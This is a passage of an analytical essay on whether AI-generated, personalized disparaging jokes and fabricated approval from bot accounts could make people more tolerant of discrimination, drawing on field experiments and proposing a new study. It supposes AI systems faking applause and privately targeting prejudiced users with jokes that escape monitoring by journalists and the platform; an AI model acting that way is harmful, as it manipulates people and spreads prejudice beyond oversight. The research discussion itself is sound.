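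In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), an AI account joined an online network and promoted accurate beliefs. About 70 percent of participants who could follow it did so at least once, and more than half of these kept following it for all three rounds. Participants moved toward its beliefs even when they partly realized it was artificial.

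That finding may not carry over to approval of jokes. A factual claim can be just as convincing when it comes from a machine, because the listener can judge the reasons given for it. A like comes with no reasons and is informative only if a person gave it, so learning that the account is artificial should reduce a like's influence more than a claim's.

Approval from obvious bots had little effect on Reddit users. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, selected 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of the people who wrote them a small award, from an account that either looked human or called itself a bot. The awards did not lead people to post more over the next 12 hours. When a bot said that the award was the result of a lottery, recipients posted slightly less than people who got no award, but the researchers did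 not correct for the many comparisons they ran, so this may be chance. Recipients were more likely to thank the human-looking account than the bot.

This is modest evidence that simulated applause wouldn't lead people to post more disparaging jokes. But the awards were for harmless posts, and each person received one award rather than hundreds of likes. Oda and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to accounts that imitate human conversation. Even if applause doesn't change what the recipient posts, a prejudiced onlooker may take it as a sign of what others accept.

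Nobody appears to have tested whether fabricated approval of a disparaging joke changes tolerance of discrimination. Researchers could measure participants' prejudice, then randomly assign them to see a neutral joke or one of three feeds with a disparaging joke. They would truthfully tell one feed group that the joke was popular, tell another that a system had written it only for them, and falsely tell the third that it was popular. Afterwards, all participants would estimate what others accept and judge a supervisor's discriminatory behavior.

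If the perceived norm drives the effect, the private joke should raise tolerance less than the applauded one, even if people find it funnier. If the private joke works just as well, the effect must come from something else, such as laughter making discrimination seem trivial, and the fourth premise would be unnecessary. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the slopes in any two groups, the researchers would need about 400 people in each, or 1,600 in all. They should also tell half of the last group that the approval is fake before asking for judgments. That group would need to be twice as large, but the comparison would show whether exposing the fake approval removes its influence.

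### What would work against the effect

People have limited time to look at posts, so a larger supply of jokes doesn't necessarily mean they see more of them. If someone looks at 200 posts and two are disparaging jokes, AI increases his exposure only if that number rises above two. If AI jokes merely replace human ones, the number stays the same, and the signal that other people accept prejudice may even weaken, because real people shared the human jokes and perhaps nobody meant the AI ones. His exposure would increase if the AI jokes replaced other posts, such as news or holiday pictures.

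Users may also grow tired of machine-made jokes, although Joshi found that people appreciated AI humor more after repeated exposure. That finding comes from jokes in a study and may not hold over months of scrolling. Personalization might delay boredom by supplying endless variations, but jokes about the same stereotype can become predictable however often the wording changes.

Backlash is a better-supported obstacle, at least if the less sexist men in the newsroom experiment did become less tolerant after sexist jokes. Personalization would weaken it by keeping the jokes away from people who dislike them. If two in every 100 viewers wrote an objection to a joke, the chance that none of 200 randomly chosen viewers objected would be about 2 percent. If targeting reduced the share of objectors to two in 1,000, that chance would rise to 67 percent. When nobody objected, viewers would see only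 approval, and none of it would need to be faked.

It is unclear how much this matters, because visible anger had a less consistent effect than visible amusement in the experiments by Thomas and colleagues. But private jokes also escape objections from people outside the audience. Journalists and monitoring groups could find the racist videos made with Veo 3 because they were public, but they couldn't easily find a joke that only one user saw. Even the platform would have to monitor its own system's output to know about it.

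AI makes subversive jokes and direct attempts to reduce prejudice equally cheap to produce. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o, which fitted its arguments to each person's moral values, or to have no conversation. Support for transgender rights rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but much of the gain had faded a week later. About 12 percent of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5 percent of the others, though the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. The experiment had no generic conversation for comparison, so it doesn't show that the tailoring helped. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) offers more support for tailoring, but it concerns replies to hostile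 posts rather than jokes.

Even if both kinds of humor are cheap to produce, a system that sends people what they already enjoy will tend to send disparaging jokes to prejudiced users and jokes against prejudice to everyone else. Crabtree and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting people for a survey and starting the conversation for them. A campaign would have to pay for ads or persuade platforms to show its jokes to users who didn't want them. Even then, a prejudiced user might misread a subversive joke as a disparaging one.

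Subversive jokes would also need a shared audience to change what people think others accept. If an AI system privately sends a prejudiced man a joke that mocks bigots, he may find it funny and still believe that his friends share his opinion of Muslims. He would have more reason to doubt that belief if he saw those friends laughing at the joke.
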